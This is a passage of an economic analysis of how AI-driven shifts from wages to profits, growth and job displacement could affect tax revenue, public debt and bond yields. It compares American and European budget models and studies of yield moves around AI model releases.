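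It was unclear which law would allow such a tariff. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, and the 10% global tariff that replaced them rested on a law with a 150-day limit. Still, such threats can work. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### A five-year illustration

This example shows how much delays and foreign ownership could cost. It uses the same invented economy as before, with labor taxed at 30%, capital at 15% and an initial labor share of 60%. The labor share falls by one percentage point a year for five years, while the economy doesn't grow.

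In the first year, 1% of GDP moves from wages to profits. The government loses 0.30% of GDP in wage tax and, if it can tax the profits at once, gets 0.15% back. In the fifth year, when 5% of GDP has moved, it loses 1.5% and gets back 0.75%. Over the five years, the net loss totals 2.25% of GDP.

If tax on the additional profits arrives three years late, the government still loses 4.5% of GDP in wage tax over the period, but it collects profit tax only for the first two years' shifts, or 0.45%. The cumulative loss is 4.05%. If another country taxes the profits instead, the government loses the full 4.5%.

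Late payment and foreign ownership look almost equally bad after five years, but their effects differ later. If the labor share then stops falling, the late payments catch up, and the annual loss shrinks from 1.2% of GDP in year five to 0.75% in year eight. If the profits are taxed abroad, the loss stays at 1.5% of GDP every year.

Extra growth can change the result completely. The next table adds one percentage point of growth a year, with the labor share falling as before. Any extra profits from that growth are also taxed immediately, late or abroad, depending on the case. All amounts are percentages of the original GDP.

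| | Five-year result without growth | With 1 point of extra growth a year | Extra growth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits taxed at once | −2.25 | +1.3 | 0.6 points a year |
| Profits taxed three years late | −4.05 | −1.3 | 1.5 points a year |
| Profits taxed abroad | −4.5 | −1.9 | 1.7 points a year |

The productivity growth that most economists expect from AI would therefore be too slow to cover the loss if the profits went abroad, while the faster growth that people in the AI industry expect would cover it easily. If the extra percentage point of growth arrives only in the fourth year, the government loses about 1.5% of GDP over the five years, even when it can tax profits immediately. These results assume that the government doesn't raise spending along with GDP.

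### The Windfall Trust's scenarios

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a Windfall Trust paper by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, gives a more detailed estimate for an average OECD country. It tracks the income that a displaced worker would have earned. Some of it becomes domestic profit, and some goes to foreign companies that the government can't tax. The rest reaches consumers through lower prices or free services, and no longer counts as anyone's taxable income. The model then adds the cost of supporting displaced workers.

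Ieong and colleagues model six scenarios over ten years. Cumulative tax revenue ranges from roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions to a 15% decline under the least favorable. After subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers, the decline is as much as 28%, even with what they call relatively modest spending. They say these results are not predictions, and they offer an online simulator in which readers can change the assumptions. They expect the effects to vary widely between countries.

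A 15% loss of tax revenue would be severe. OECD countries collect about 34% of GDP in tax on average, so a typical government would lose around 5% of GDP a year. In the illustration above, the labor share would have to fall by about three points a year for ten years to cause a loss that large, even if all the profits went abroad. The US labor share fell at roughly a third of that pace in the first three quarters of 2026. Many OECD governments tax wages more heavily than 30%, so a somewhat smaller fall might be enough, but the worst scenario still requires far more displacement than any country has seen.

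The favorable end of the range is gloomier than the Yale Budget Lab's July projections for the United States in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026). Those projections show rapid AI growth raising federal revenue despite a shift in income toward capital. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the companies that would earn the profits are based in the United States, whereas an average OECD country is more likely to buy from them.

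### Could the revenue arrive early?

Some tax revenue from AI can arrive before the profits do. Share prices reflect expected future earnings, so a shareholder who sells during a boom pays tax on those earnings years before the company makes them. Technology companies also pay many employees partly in shares. These employees owe ordinary income tax on the shares' value when the shares become theirs, and the employer withholds it as it does from a salary. Building a data center creates taxable income too. Electricians and construction workers earn wages, and the chip seller makes a profit on the same servers whose cost its customer deducts.

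Receipts from individuals fit this argument. People pay tax on most capital gains directly instead of through withholding. Nonwithheld income tax payments rose by $105 billion, or 11%, in fiscal year 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, nonwithheld income and payroll taxes rose by $75 billion, or 9%. But postponed deadlines distort the 2025 comparison, and the totals include tax on self-employment and business income. CBO expects to understand the 2026 receipts better as more detailed data arrive over the next two years.

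US corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the nine months to June 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Yet American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). At the 21% corporate tax rate, that increase would bring in about $250 billion. Some of the earnings probably arose abroad or in businesses that don't pay corporate tax, but the gap is still large.

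Part of the corporate shortfall should be temporary. Companies that have already deducted the full cost of their equipment cannot deduct it again in later years. And since July 2026, both years in a year-on-year comparison have fallen under the new law, so its introduction no longer explains much of any decline. But corporate tax would recover from a small base. The CBO forecast $404 billion in corporate tax for 2026 and $1.8 trillion in payroll tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If payroll tax fell by a tenth, corporate tax would have to rise by almost 45% to replace the lost revenue.

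AI may also help governments collect taxes that people already owe. Moody's, citing IMF data, estimates that better digital administration could add up to 1.3% of GDP in revenue in countries with weak enforcement (Fortune, 2026). A gain of 1.3% would cover most of the fifth-year loss in the illustration, even if all the profits were taxed abroad, though countries with efficient tax offices have less to gain.

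Revenue from capital gains can fall as quickly as it rises. When share prices drop, investors have fewer gains to realize and can use their losses to offset those they do realize. US federal tax on capital gains fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com boom ended, even though the internet went on to transform the economy much as its supporters had expected.

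## Do budget models predict more debt or less?

Most American budget models predict that AI will leave the government with less debt than it would otherwise have, though usually no less than it has now. But in a new European model, AI worsens the budget if public services grow along with people's incomes, and improves it if they don't. Nearly all these results depend on whether government spending keeps pace with a faster-growing economy, so they conflict less than they appear to.

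### American debt over thirty years

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, look furthest ahead. They also wrote the World Commerce Review article cited earlier, and Elmendorf used to direct the CBO. They start from the CBO's long-term projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. That projection already assumes that AI raises annual productivity growth slightly, by 0.1 percentage points, over the next decade. They add a larger AI effect and estimate what would happen to the debt if Congress changed nothing. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

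They measure AI's effect through total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. In three of their four scenarios, AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points in nonfarm businesses, which make up about three quarters of the economy. Companies respond by investing more, and GDP is 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty. In the other scenario, the productivity boost is twice as large.

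| Who gets the extra income | Workers who lose jobs | GDP in 2056 compared with the baseline | Debt in 2056 (baseline 175%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to income | None | +16% | 136% (−39 points) |
| Only the richest fifth | None | +16% | 126% (−49) |
| Only the richest fifth | 2% | +16% | 126% (−49) |
| Only capital owners in the richest fifth | 6% | +35% | 126% (−49) |

Debt falls further when only the richest fifth gain, because their average federal tax rate is 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. This supports the earlier point that inequality can help the budget, as long as the rich receive much of their income as pay.

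The table seems to show no cost to the government from the loss of 2% of jobs, about 3 million, because Dynan and colleagues did not estimate that scenario separately. They assumed that other workers would make up the lost output, left out the cost of benefits for the people without jobs, and carried over the 49 points from the scenario without job losses. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP.

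When all the gains go to capital owners, twice as much extra growth produces the same 49-point reduction, because the government taxes the extra income at a much lower rate, which the paper puts at 15%. The paper assumes that half of the income comes from new investments that only just cover their financing costs, and that this half is taxed at about 10%. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. On this half, the company pays 21% and shareholders pay an effective 9% on what remains, for a total of 28%. The average is 19%, which the paper reduces to 15% to allow for tax evasion. If highly paid workers shared in the gains, debt would be 94 points below the baseline, at about 81% of GDP. This is the only version in which the United States would have clearly less debt than it has today.

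### Why the gain may be partly illusory

In the scenario where everyone gains, only 2 of the 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 7 come from the effect of a larger economy on existing debt, minus the cost of higher interest rates. The other 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP.

Some of that lag comes from current law. After people retire, their Social Security pensions rise only with prices, so existing retirees don't share in faster growth. Higher incomes also make fewer people eligible for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Some of the lag comes from the CBO's forecasting methods. The CBO assumes faster growth won't affect spending on Medicare, the health program for older people, for the first ten years. Discretionary spending, which includes defense, research and transportation, rises only with inflation for most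 of that time. As a share of GDP, it falls from 6.1% in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

Dynan and colleagues call the improvement partly illusory because Congress has not behaved this way in the past. Discretionary spending has roughly kept pace with GDP for decades, and so has federal revenue. If Congress kept spending at its baseline share of GDP, only about 9 points of the 39-point improvement would remain, and debt would reach roughly 166% of GDP instead of 136%.

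Faster growth would still give Congress a choice it doesn't have now, between less debt and more public services, without raising tax rates. To reduce the debt, Congress would have to let pensions fall behind wages and let defense and research shrink relative to the economy for thirty years. It could do this by passing no new benefits, which is politically easier than cutting existing ones, but voters might still see this as a cut.

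### American deficits over ten years

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) examines a shorter period and a productivity boost that it describes as once in a generation. It models a broad traditional boom, a boom that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. In the traditional boom, the annual deficit falls from about 6% of GDP to 2%. *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036.

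AI also has five effects that would offset more than half of this gain, according to Harris and colleagues. The sizes below are from Bove.

| Effect of AI | Cost to the budget | Size |
|---|---|---|
| People live longer | More pensions and health care | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Income shifts to capital | A lower average tax rate | No figure given |
| Fewer people work | Less tax and more income support | About 6 million fewer workers by 2036 |
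| Interest rates rise | Higher cost of federal debt | About $60 billion by 2036 |
| Countries race to build AI weapons | More defense spending | More than $350 billion over ten years |

After these effects, about $1 trillion or less of the annual saving is left, and the deficit is probably still above 4% of GDP. Interest and defense account for less than $100 billion of the more than $1.1 trillion lost each year, if the defense spending is spread evenly over the decade. The rest must come mainly from longer lives, lower-taxed income and fewer workers.

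Better health care is hard to account for in a budget model because it can increase government spending. Bove mentions a system that identifies hospital patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and is associated with a 17% fall in mortality. Most of the people it saves would later collect pensions and need more care. But AI could also make care cheaper, particularly by reducing administrative work, which accounts for about a quarter of spending in health programs.

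In an earlier paper, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) examined how AI could affect federal spending on older people by changing death rates, health care prices and demand for care. They found that these changes could raise the annual deficit in 2044 by as much as 1.63% of GDP or lower it by as much as 0.82%. Health effects alone could therefore offset a substantial part of the budget gain from growth or add modestly to it.

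### The Yale Budget Lab's estimates

The Yale Budget Lab published separate estimates of AI's effect on debt and on tax revenue. In May, it estimated the effect on debt by putting forecasts from a survey of economists and technologists into a simple model of the American economy. In the model, productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. If everyone who loses a job finds another, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%, as Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports.

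| Yale scenario (May 2026) | Federal debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge with full employment | 100.3 |
| Surge with fewer workers and about $5,500 a year in support for each person displaced | 108 |
| Surge with fewer workers and about $42,000 a year in support | 112 |

Most of the added debt comes from having fewer people at work. Lower employment, together with modest support for those out of work, adds nearly 8 points to the debt ratio. Making that support almost eight times as generous adds only 4 more. Debt still stays below the baseline in every case, although Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree."

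The July estimate by Iselin and Nunn covers tax revenue but not spending. The $216 billion gain they estimate for 2030 would put revenue 3.3% above the CBO's baseline. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of national income, so the shift toward capital cancels roughly half of the extra revenue. Iselin told Axios that the government would leave "a lot of revenue on the table" unless it changed how it taxes capital.

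Estimates based on weaker growth show much smaller benefits. Third Way, a center-left think tank, combined the Penn Wharton Budget Model's cautious productivity forecast with the CBO's rules of thumb and found that the US deficit would be only 0.3% of GDP lower by 2035. Among OECD countries, debt could be about 10 points lower by the mid-2030s if AI raised both productivity and employment, according to OECD modeling described in Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Won’t Magically Fix the Debt Problem Facing Major Economies* (2026). Debt would still rise from around 110% of GDP to roughly 150%.

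### A model of the European welfare state

European governments pay for more services out of taxes than the American government does, and most of them tax labor considerably more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this situation. It compares the economy before and after a wave of automation, without specifying how long the change takes, and measures the primary deficit as a share of value added (roughly GDP before consumption taxes).

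The authors start with a budget identity, an equation that is true by definition:

**b = s<sub>E</sub> − τ<sub>L</sub>s<sub>L</sub> − τ<sub>K</sub>(1 − s<sub>L</sub>) − τ<sub>c</sub>(1 − s<sub>E</sub>) − other**

| Symbol | Meaning | EU value in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| b | Primary deficit | |
| s<sub>E</sub> | Spending on public services, as a share of value added | 18.3% |
| s<sub>L</sub> | Labor share | 51.9% |
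| τ<sub>L</sub> | Tax rate on labor | 37.0% |
| τ<sub>K</sub> | Tax rate on capital income | 19.6% |
| τ<sub>c</sub> | Tax rate on private consumption | 19.6% |

"Other" covers the remaining taxes, minus pensions, other cash benefits and the rest of government spending. In the main results it stays constant as a share of value added. If tax rates don't change either, the deficit changes by:

**Δb = (1 + τ<sub>c</sub>) × Δs<sub>E</sub> − (τ<sub>L</sub> − τ<sub>K</sub>) × Δs<sub>L</sub>**

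When public services take up one more percentage point of the economy, the deficit rises by about 1.2 points, because the government pays for the services and also loses tax on private consumption. When the labor share falls by a point, the deficit rises by 0.174 points, because the two tax rates differ by 17.4 points. The earlier illustration used the same mechanism with a gap of 15 points.

The identity doesn't determine how AI will change either share, so Bastani and colleagues use a task model. It divides the economy into a market sector and a public-service sector, which includes health care, education, social work, public administration and defense. Producing anything requires many tasks, each of which accounts for an equal part of the total cost. Machines can do some tasks, and the rest need a worker. Machines currently perform about 54% of tasks in the market sector and 22% in public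 services, based on labor shares of 46% and 78%.

The cost of producing one unit of output in either sector is:

**unit cost = c<sup>I</sup> × W<sup>1 − I</sup>**

Here c is the cost of a task when a machine does it, W is the cost when a worker does it, and I is the share of tasks that machines do. At the start, a machine is 20% cheaper than a worker. AI then raises I by 5 percentage points in the market sector and by 2.5 percentage points in public services.

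Each percentage point of automation in a sector lowers that sector's labor share by one point. Weighted by sector size, the total decline is about 4.5 points. Global labor shares fell by roughly 5 points between 1975 and 2012, so the change is comparable to several decades of past automation.

Market companies can now produce more cheaply. They rent more machines at an unchanged world price and compete for workers until higher wages have used up the savings. The capital stock grows by 23% when services follow demand, and wages rise by 2.8%. By assumption, everybody still has a job. Workers earn more in total, but their share of income shrinks because capital income grows much faster.

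Higher wages then make public services more expensive compared with market goods. A hospital has to pay nurses enough to keep them from taking other jobs, even if each nurse treats no more patients than before. The economist William Baumol described this rise in relative costs in 1967, and it is known as the Baumol effect. In the model, it raises the relative cost of public services by 1.5%.

The effect on the budget depends on how governments respond. In the main case, the government provides roughly the public services that households would choose if they were paying. People don't cut back on schools and hospitals enough to offset the higher cost, so spending on services rises slightly as a share of the economy. In the alternative case, the government provides the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before.

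| EU result (change) | Services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Quantity of public services | +11.3% | 0% |
| Deficit, through public-service spending | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Deficit, through the lower labor share | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

(The last three rows are in percentage points of value added. Rounding accounts for small differences.)

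When public services follow demand, the economy grows by 12% but the deficit worsens by nearly 1% of value added. Tax receipts also grow, but more slowly than the economy. The Baumol effect is small, adding less than a tenth of a point. Public services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, a considerable improvement but less than the 11.3% people would want.

In this model, automating public services faster widens the deficit. It makes services cheaper, but it also makes the economy larger, which raises demand for public services, and all the additional income goes to lightly taxed capital. When market automation rises by 5 points, the deficit grows by 0.83 points if public services aren't automated and by 0.92 points if they are automated equally. By contrast, AI that helps teachers and doctors do more work without replacing them improves the budget.

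Bastani and colleagues leave out the possibility that people want more health care as they get richer, which could make the Baumol effect stronger. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that faster productivity growth elsewhere will raise American health care prices, with health spending reaching 21.7% of GDP by 2035, and that the budget will get worse as a result. That seems too confident, since AI could also reduce the cost of care. But the argument points to a weakness in the thirty-year American projections, which leave Medicare spending unchanged for a decade while the rest of the economy speeds up.

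### Country differences and foreign owners

If public services follow demand, the same automation worsens the deficit by 1.43% of value added in Slovakia but only 0.41% in Luxembourg. Germany, at 0.86%, is near the EU average, and France is at 0.59%. Most of the difference comes from the gap between taxes on labor and capital, which is 29 percentage points in Slovakia and 7 in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. If public services are held fixed, the deficit improves in all 27 EU countries.

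A country's result can depend heavily on how income is classified. Greece has the second-largest deterioration in the main results, partly because all self-employment earnings count as capital income. If two thirds of those earnings count as labor income instead, Greece drops to 23rd.

Foreign ownership could matter more than any of these differences. If foreign investors finance all the capital that AI adds, and governments tax capital income only when it belongs to residents, the deficit worsens by 2.9% of value added even if public services don't grow. The owners take the new income abroad, where the government can tax neither the profits nor their spending. Residents gain only through slightly higher wages. If governments could tax the income where companies use the capital, the deficit would worsen by only 0.8% when services follow demand and 0.2% when they are fixed.

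This is the strongest quantitative support in the four models for concern about countries that import AI. It is also an extreme case, because Bastani and colleagues assume that residents receive no income from assets abroad. European investors already own shares in American AI companies and would probably finance some of the new data centers.

### Why the models disagree

Most of the debt reduction that Dynan and colleagues project comes from spending growing more slowly than GDP. Bastani and colleagues project a lower deficit if public services stay fixed and a higher one if services grow. The two papers' results would therefore largely agree under the same spending policy, even though the papers cover different continents and their main results have opposite signs.

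Slower growth in pensions and other cash benefits can also reverse the European result. These benefits cost 17.6% of value added in the EU, about as much as the public services in the model. The main calculation assumes that benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rise only with wages, their cost falls by about 1.5% of value added, and if they rise only with prices, by about 2%. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point deterioration, so the budget improves overall. The predicted deterioration holds only if governments raise benefits as fast as the economy grows, or if many more people need them.

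The models also measure different things. A higher primary deficit doesn't immediately mean a higher debt ratio, because the economy has grown. For example, if output rose by 12% at once, a debt ratio of 80% of GDP would fall to about 71%. An extra deficit of 0.8% of GDP a year would then take around 11 years to bring the ratio back to 80%.

Finally, the American models assume either progressive taxes or a fairly large gain for workers in most of their scenarios. The European model applies the same tax rate to every worker, so it misses the extra revenue from rising pay at the top. It also leaves out unusually high AI profits, which could bring in more tax than ordinary capital income if governments managed to tax them. Both omissions make the European result somewhat too pessimistic, though the assumption of full employment has the opposite effect.

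### Will revenue keep pace with output?

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the IMF, thinks governments expect too much from AI. In a 2026 column for Project Syndicate, he argues that tax revenue probably won't grow as fast as output, because AI will raise capital's share of income. Governments could tax capital more, but its owners are politically powerful and can move their money. Even if revenue does grow, politicians may spend it, and Rogoff notes that being rich doesn't prevent bankruptcy.

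The models support his claim about revenue if capital owners receive most of the gains. In Europe, tax receipts grow more slowly than value added, and in the United States the shift of income to capital halves the revenue gain that Iselin and Nunn would otherwise expect. But when American workers share in the growth, revenue rises slightly faster than GDP, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets.

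Slower revenue growth also isn't enough to raise debt. In Dynan and colleagues' capital-only scenario, the government taxes the new income at just 15%, and debt still ends 49 points below the baseline. Rogoff's argument about spending is therefore more important, and the historical record mostly supports it. The 1990s internet boom is a partial exception. Annual tax revenue rose by 2.2% of GDP and the deficit shrank, according to earlier Brookings research cited by Bove, but the gains were gone within a decade.

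Rogoff also expects the transition to be costly, with layoffs of white-collar workers, cyberattacks and an expensive arms race. He thinks AI is more likely to worsen deficits before improving them. None of the four models can confirm or refute that, since they give little information about the order in which costs and benefits arrive.

### Is debt no worry either way?

The economist Dean Baker takes almost the opposite view, arguing in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026) that there is no reason to worry about the debt whether or not AI is a bubble.

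If it is a bubble and it bursts, he expects AI investment worth 1.6% of GDP to nearly disappear. Share prices could fall by 20 to 30%, which would destroy $16 trillion to $24 trillion of wealth. People usually spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by another 1.5 to 2.2% of GDP. The country would fall into a severe recession. The deficit would rise, but the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, and putting people back to work would matter more than the debt.

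Baker expects the economy to grow much faster than the CBO forecasts if AI is not a bubble. One extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would add $4 trillion to annual GDP by 2036, or about $30,000 per household. If the government meanwhile borrowed $2 trillion a year instead of $1 trillion, its debt would be $10 trillion higher after a decade, and interest on the extra debt would cost $350 billion to $400 billion a year. Baker thinks few people would give up $4 trillion of income to avoid that interest.

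Baker's calculation is persuasive about the country's living standards but less so about the budget, because most of the $4 trillion belongs to households and companies. If the federal government collected its usual 17.5% of that, it would receive about $700 billion, still enough to pay the interest. But if Congress let all spending grow with the economy, spending would rise by more than $900 billion, leaving nothing for the interest. His conclusion therefore depends on the same spending restraint as the larger models.

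The two cases also don't cover everything that could happen. Baker's boom explicitly avoids a labor market disaster, but AI could displace many workers and still justify today's share prices. AI shares could also crash while the technology kept improving, as internet shares did after 2000, and the government would lose tax on capital gains and wages at the same time. Interest rates are also more likely to fall in a recession when investors trust the government's finances. In 2016, US federal debt was only 76% of GDP and interest rates were well below growth, a cushion that the Center for American Progress expects to disappear soon.

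### What the models leave out

The largest omission is the speed of the AI transition. Dynan and colleagues explicitly leave out AI's immediate effects and assume that companies shed jobs at a moderate pace. When demand for a profession declines over decades, many of its members retire and fewer young people join, but if demand collapses in two years, its members all need new jobs at once. In the European model, all displaced workers find new jobs.

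The revenue gains from faster growth start small. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), an extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise annual federal revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. Layoffs, by contrast, can reach their full size within a year or two.

Suppose the 6 million people in the projection by Harris and colleagues stop working by 2028 instead of 2036. If each earned $70,000 and paid tax at 30%, the government would lose $126 billion a year in revenue. Supporting them would cost $33 billion a year at the lower amount in Yale's model and about $250 billion at the higher one. If companies don't yet pay tax on the resulting profits, the lost revenue and support together come to between $160 billion and $380 billion a year. That is more than the extra revenue in 2028 but far less than the extra revenue in 2036. If the government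 paid the lower amount and promptly taxed the profits at 15%, it would come out slightly ahead even in 2028. The same number of layoffs can therefore help create a revenue gap or leave the government with money to spare, depending on when they happen.

The version of Bastani and colleagues' model that comes closest to describing the first few years holds the amount of capital fixed. Companies automate tasks but have to compete for the same machines, so output rises by only 0.6% and wages fall by 9 to 10%. The deficit grows by 0.47% of value added if services follow demand and shrinks by 0.34% if they stay fixed. With fixed services, the deficit shrinks less than in the main results because the economy hardly grows, so spending on services falls less relative to it. When services follow demand, the deficit grows less than in the main results because lower wages make services cheaper to provide.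 But a government would struggle to cut the pay of nurses and teachers by a tenth, and some private companies would dismiss workers instead of lowering their pay.

None of the four models includes an investor panic, in which bondholders demand higher yields because they fear that tax revenue will fall. In the American projections, any rise in interest rates is gradual and results from faster economic growth. If faster growth didn't raise rates at all, debt in 2056 would be another 12 points lower in the scenario where everyone gains. The European model excludes interest on debt altogether.

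The models also leave out the fastest growth that people in the AI industry consider possible. In Dynan and colleagues' most dramatic scenario, GDP takes nearly thirty years to rise as far above the baseline as it does by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Growth as fast as Anthropic's scenario would leave spending under current law much further behind GDP, so the debt ratio could fall faster than any of these models project. It would also compress decades of job losses into a few years, and Congress would be deciding how much to spend on displaced workers before it knew how much of the new income it could tax.

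## How have bond markets reacted to AI?

US government bond yields have tended to fall in the weeks around major AI model releases. But long-term yields rose by about a percentage point between February and October 2026, and the AI industry's borrowing may be part of the reason. Economists disagree about the causes of both movements, and neither shows whether investors expect AI to reduce tax revenue from wages.

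### Why AI should affect interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, savings become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. It adds that people who expect AI to cause human extinction have no reason to save, so either expectation should raise real rates.

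A standard formula in their paper relates the interest rate to growth and uncertainty:

**r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)**

Here r is the real interest rate on a safe loan, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The term ρ measures impatience, including the risk of dying before the borrower repays. Var is the variance of growth, or how uncertain people are about it. The term σ measures how willing people are to consume less in one year in exchange for more in another, and economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2.

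With σ at 1, ρ at 1% and no uncertainty, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives 31%.

Uncertainty lowers the interest rate because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If σ is 0.5, for example, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points. But if the standard deviation of growth (roughly, its typical distance from the average) rises from 2 to 10 percentage points, the rate falls by about 1.9 points. News that AI might bring either a boom or mass unemployment could therefore leave interest rates almost unchanged, even if people expected faster growth on average.

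The effect of an AI boom on public debt also depends on σ. If σ is 1, the real interest rate eventually rises by as much as growth does, so r minus g returns to its original level. Apart from any extra tax revenue, the debt ratio then benefits only while the government is still paying the lower yields on its older bonds. If σ is 0.5, the interest rate rises by twice as much as growth, which makes existing debt harder to carry in the long run. If σ is above 1, the interest rate rises by less than growth, and existing debt becomes easier to carry in the long run.

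The historical data broadly support the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues also find that interest rates rise with expected growth in forecasts covering 89 countries. But these data come almost entirely from periods of ordinary growth, so they can't show how rates would behave in an economy growing 30% a year.

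When Chow and two fellow economists first made the argument in a January 2023 forum post, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low interest rates may be weaker evidence against rapid AI growth if AI's gains go mostly to a minority. Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which AI automates most human labor. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). People who live on wages gain little from the boom and want somewhere safe to save, so they accept very low returns. The gap between expected returns on shares and on safe bonds widens from 6% to more than 20%.

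The result depends heavily on the model. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) earlier found that interest rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived. In that model, each household's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much AI labor it will control.

In slides for a Bank of England event, Korinek similarly says that AI investment raises the neutral interest rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy), while job disruption lowers it because worried workers save more. In theory, AI news could therefore move yields in either direction.

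### How yields move around model releases

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on some US government bonds (Treasuries) fell by more than 10 basis points, or 0.1 percentage points, compared with 30 trading days before the release, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward.

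Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, and outside experts did receive some of the models early. The early start also makes other causes harder to rule out, because a longer window contains more unrelated news.

To find out how easily chance could produce this pattern, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, random dates produced a change as large as the real one about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. A stricter test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% for the shorter window.

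Yields fell significantly only around releases that raised expectations of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when the first general AI system would appear. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by more, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 for Treasuries with maturities of 10 to 20 years.

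No single release explains the result. It holds without the GPT-4 launch, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when the banking panic could have affected bond markets. The direction also stays the same when Andrews and Farboodi remove any two or three dates, though some combinations make the result statistically insignificant.

Other researchers also find falls, though not always large ones. PIMCO, a large bond investment firm, tracked 43 release days since January 2023 and found that long-term real rates tended to fall. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, measured how four estimates of the neutral rate changed in the three days around each of 26 releases. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release. The difference is partly because they exclude the term premium,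 the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Their narrow window also misses most of the decline that Andrews and Farboodi find before release day.

### Open and closed models

The Andrews and Farboodi sample contains only closed models, which the developer keeps on its own servers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run or modify, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Its sample has 23 open and 24 closed models.

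Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by roughly 10 around releases of open ones. The average effect of all 47 releases was close to zero. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the upward trend in yields, but the difference between open and closed models is more robust.

This gap between open and closed models is hard to explain if yields respond to AI progress itself, because both kinds of model use similar technology. Björkegren found little sign that the gap reflects the models' quality, distance from the frontier or country of origin. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the central finding of Andrews and Farboodi. However, Andrews and Farboodi report that their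 results remain similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek to their sample.

Investors may care who will earn the profits. A better closed model should bring more income to a few companies, whereas a better open model spreads the gains among its users and may lead many ordinary businesses to borrow to buy their own computers. But a few dozen releases can be divided into groups in many ways, and the two studies' disagreement over Metaculus forecasts suggests that some of these patterns will disappear with more data.

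### Why would good AI news lower yields?

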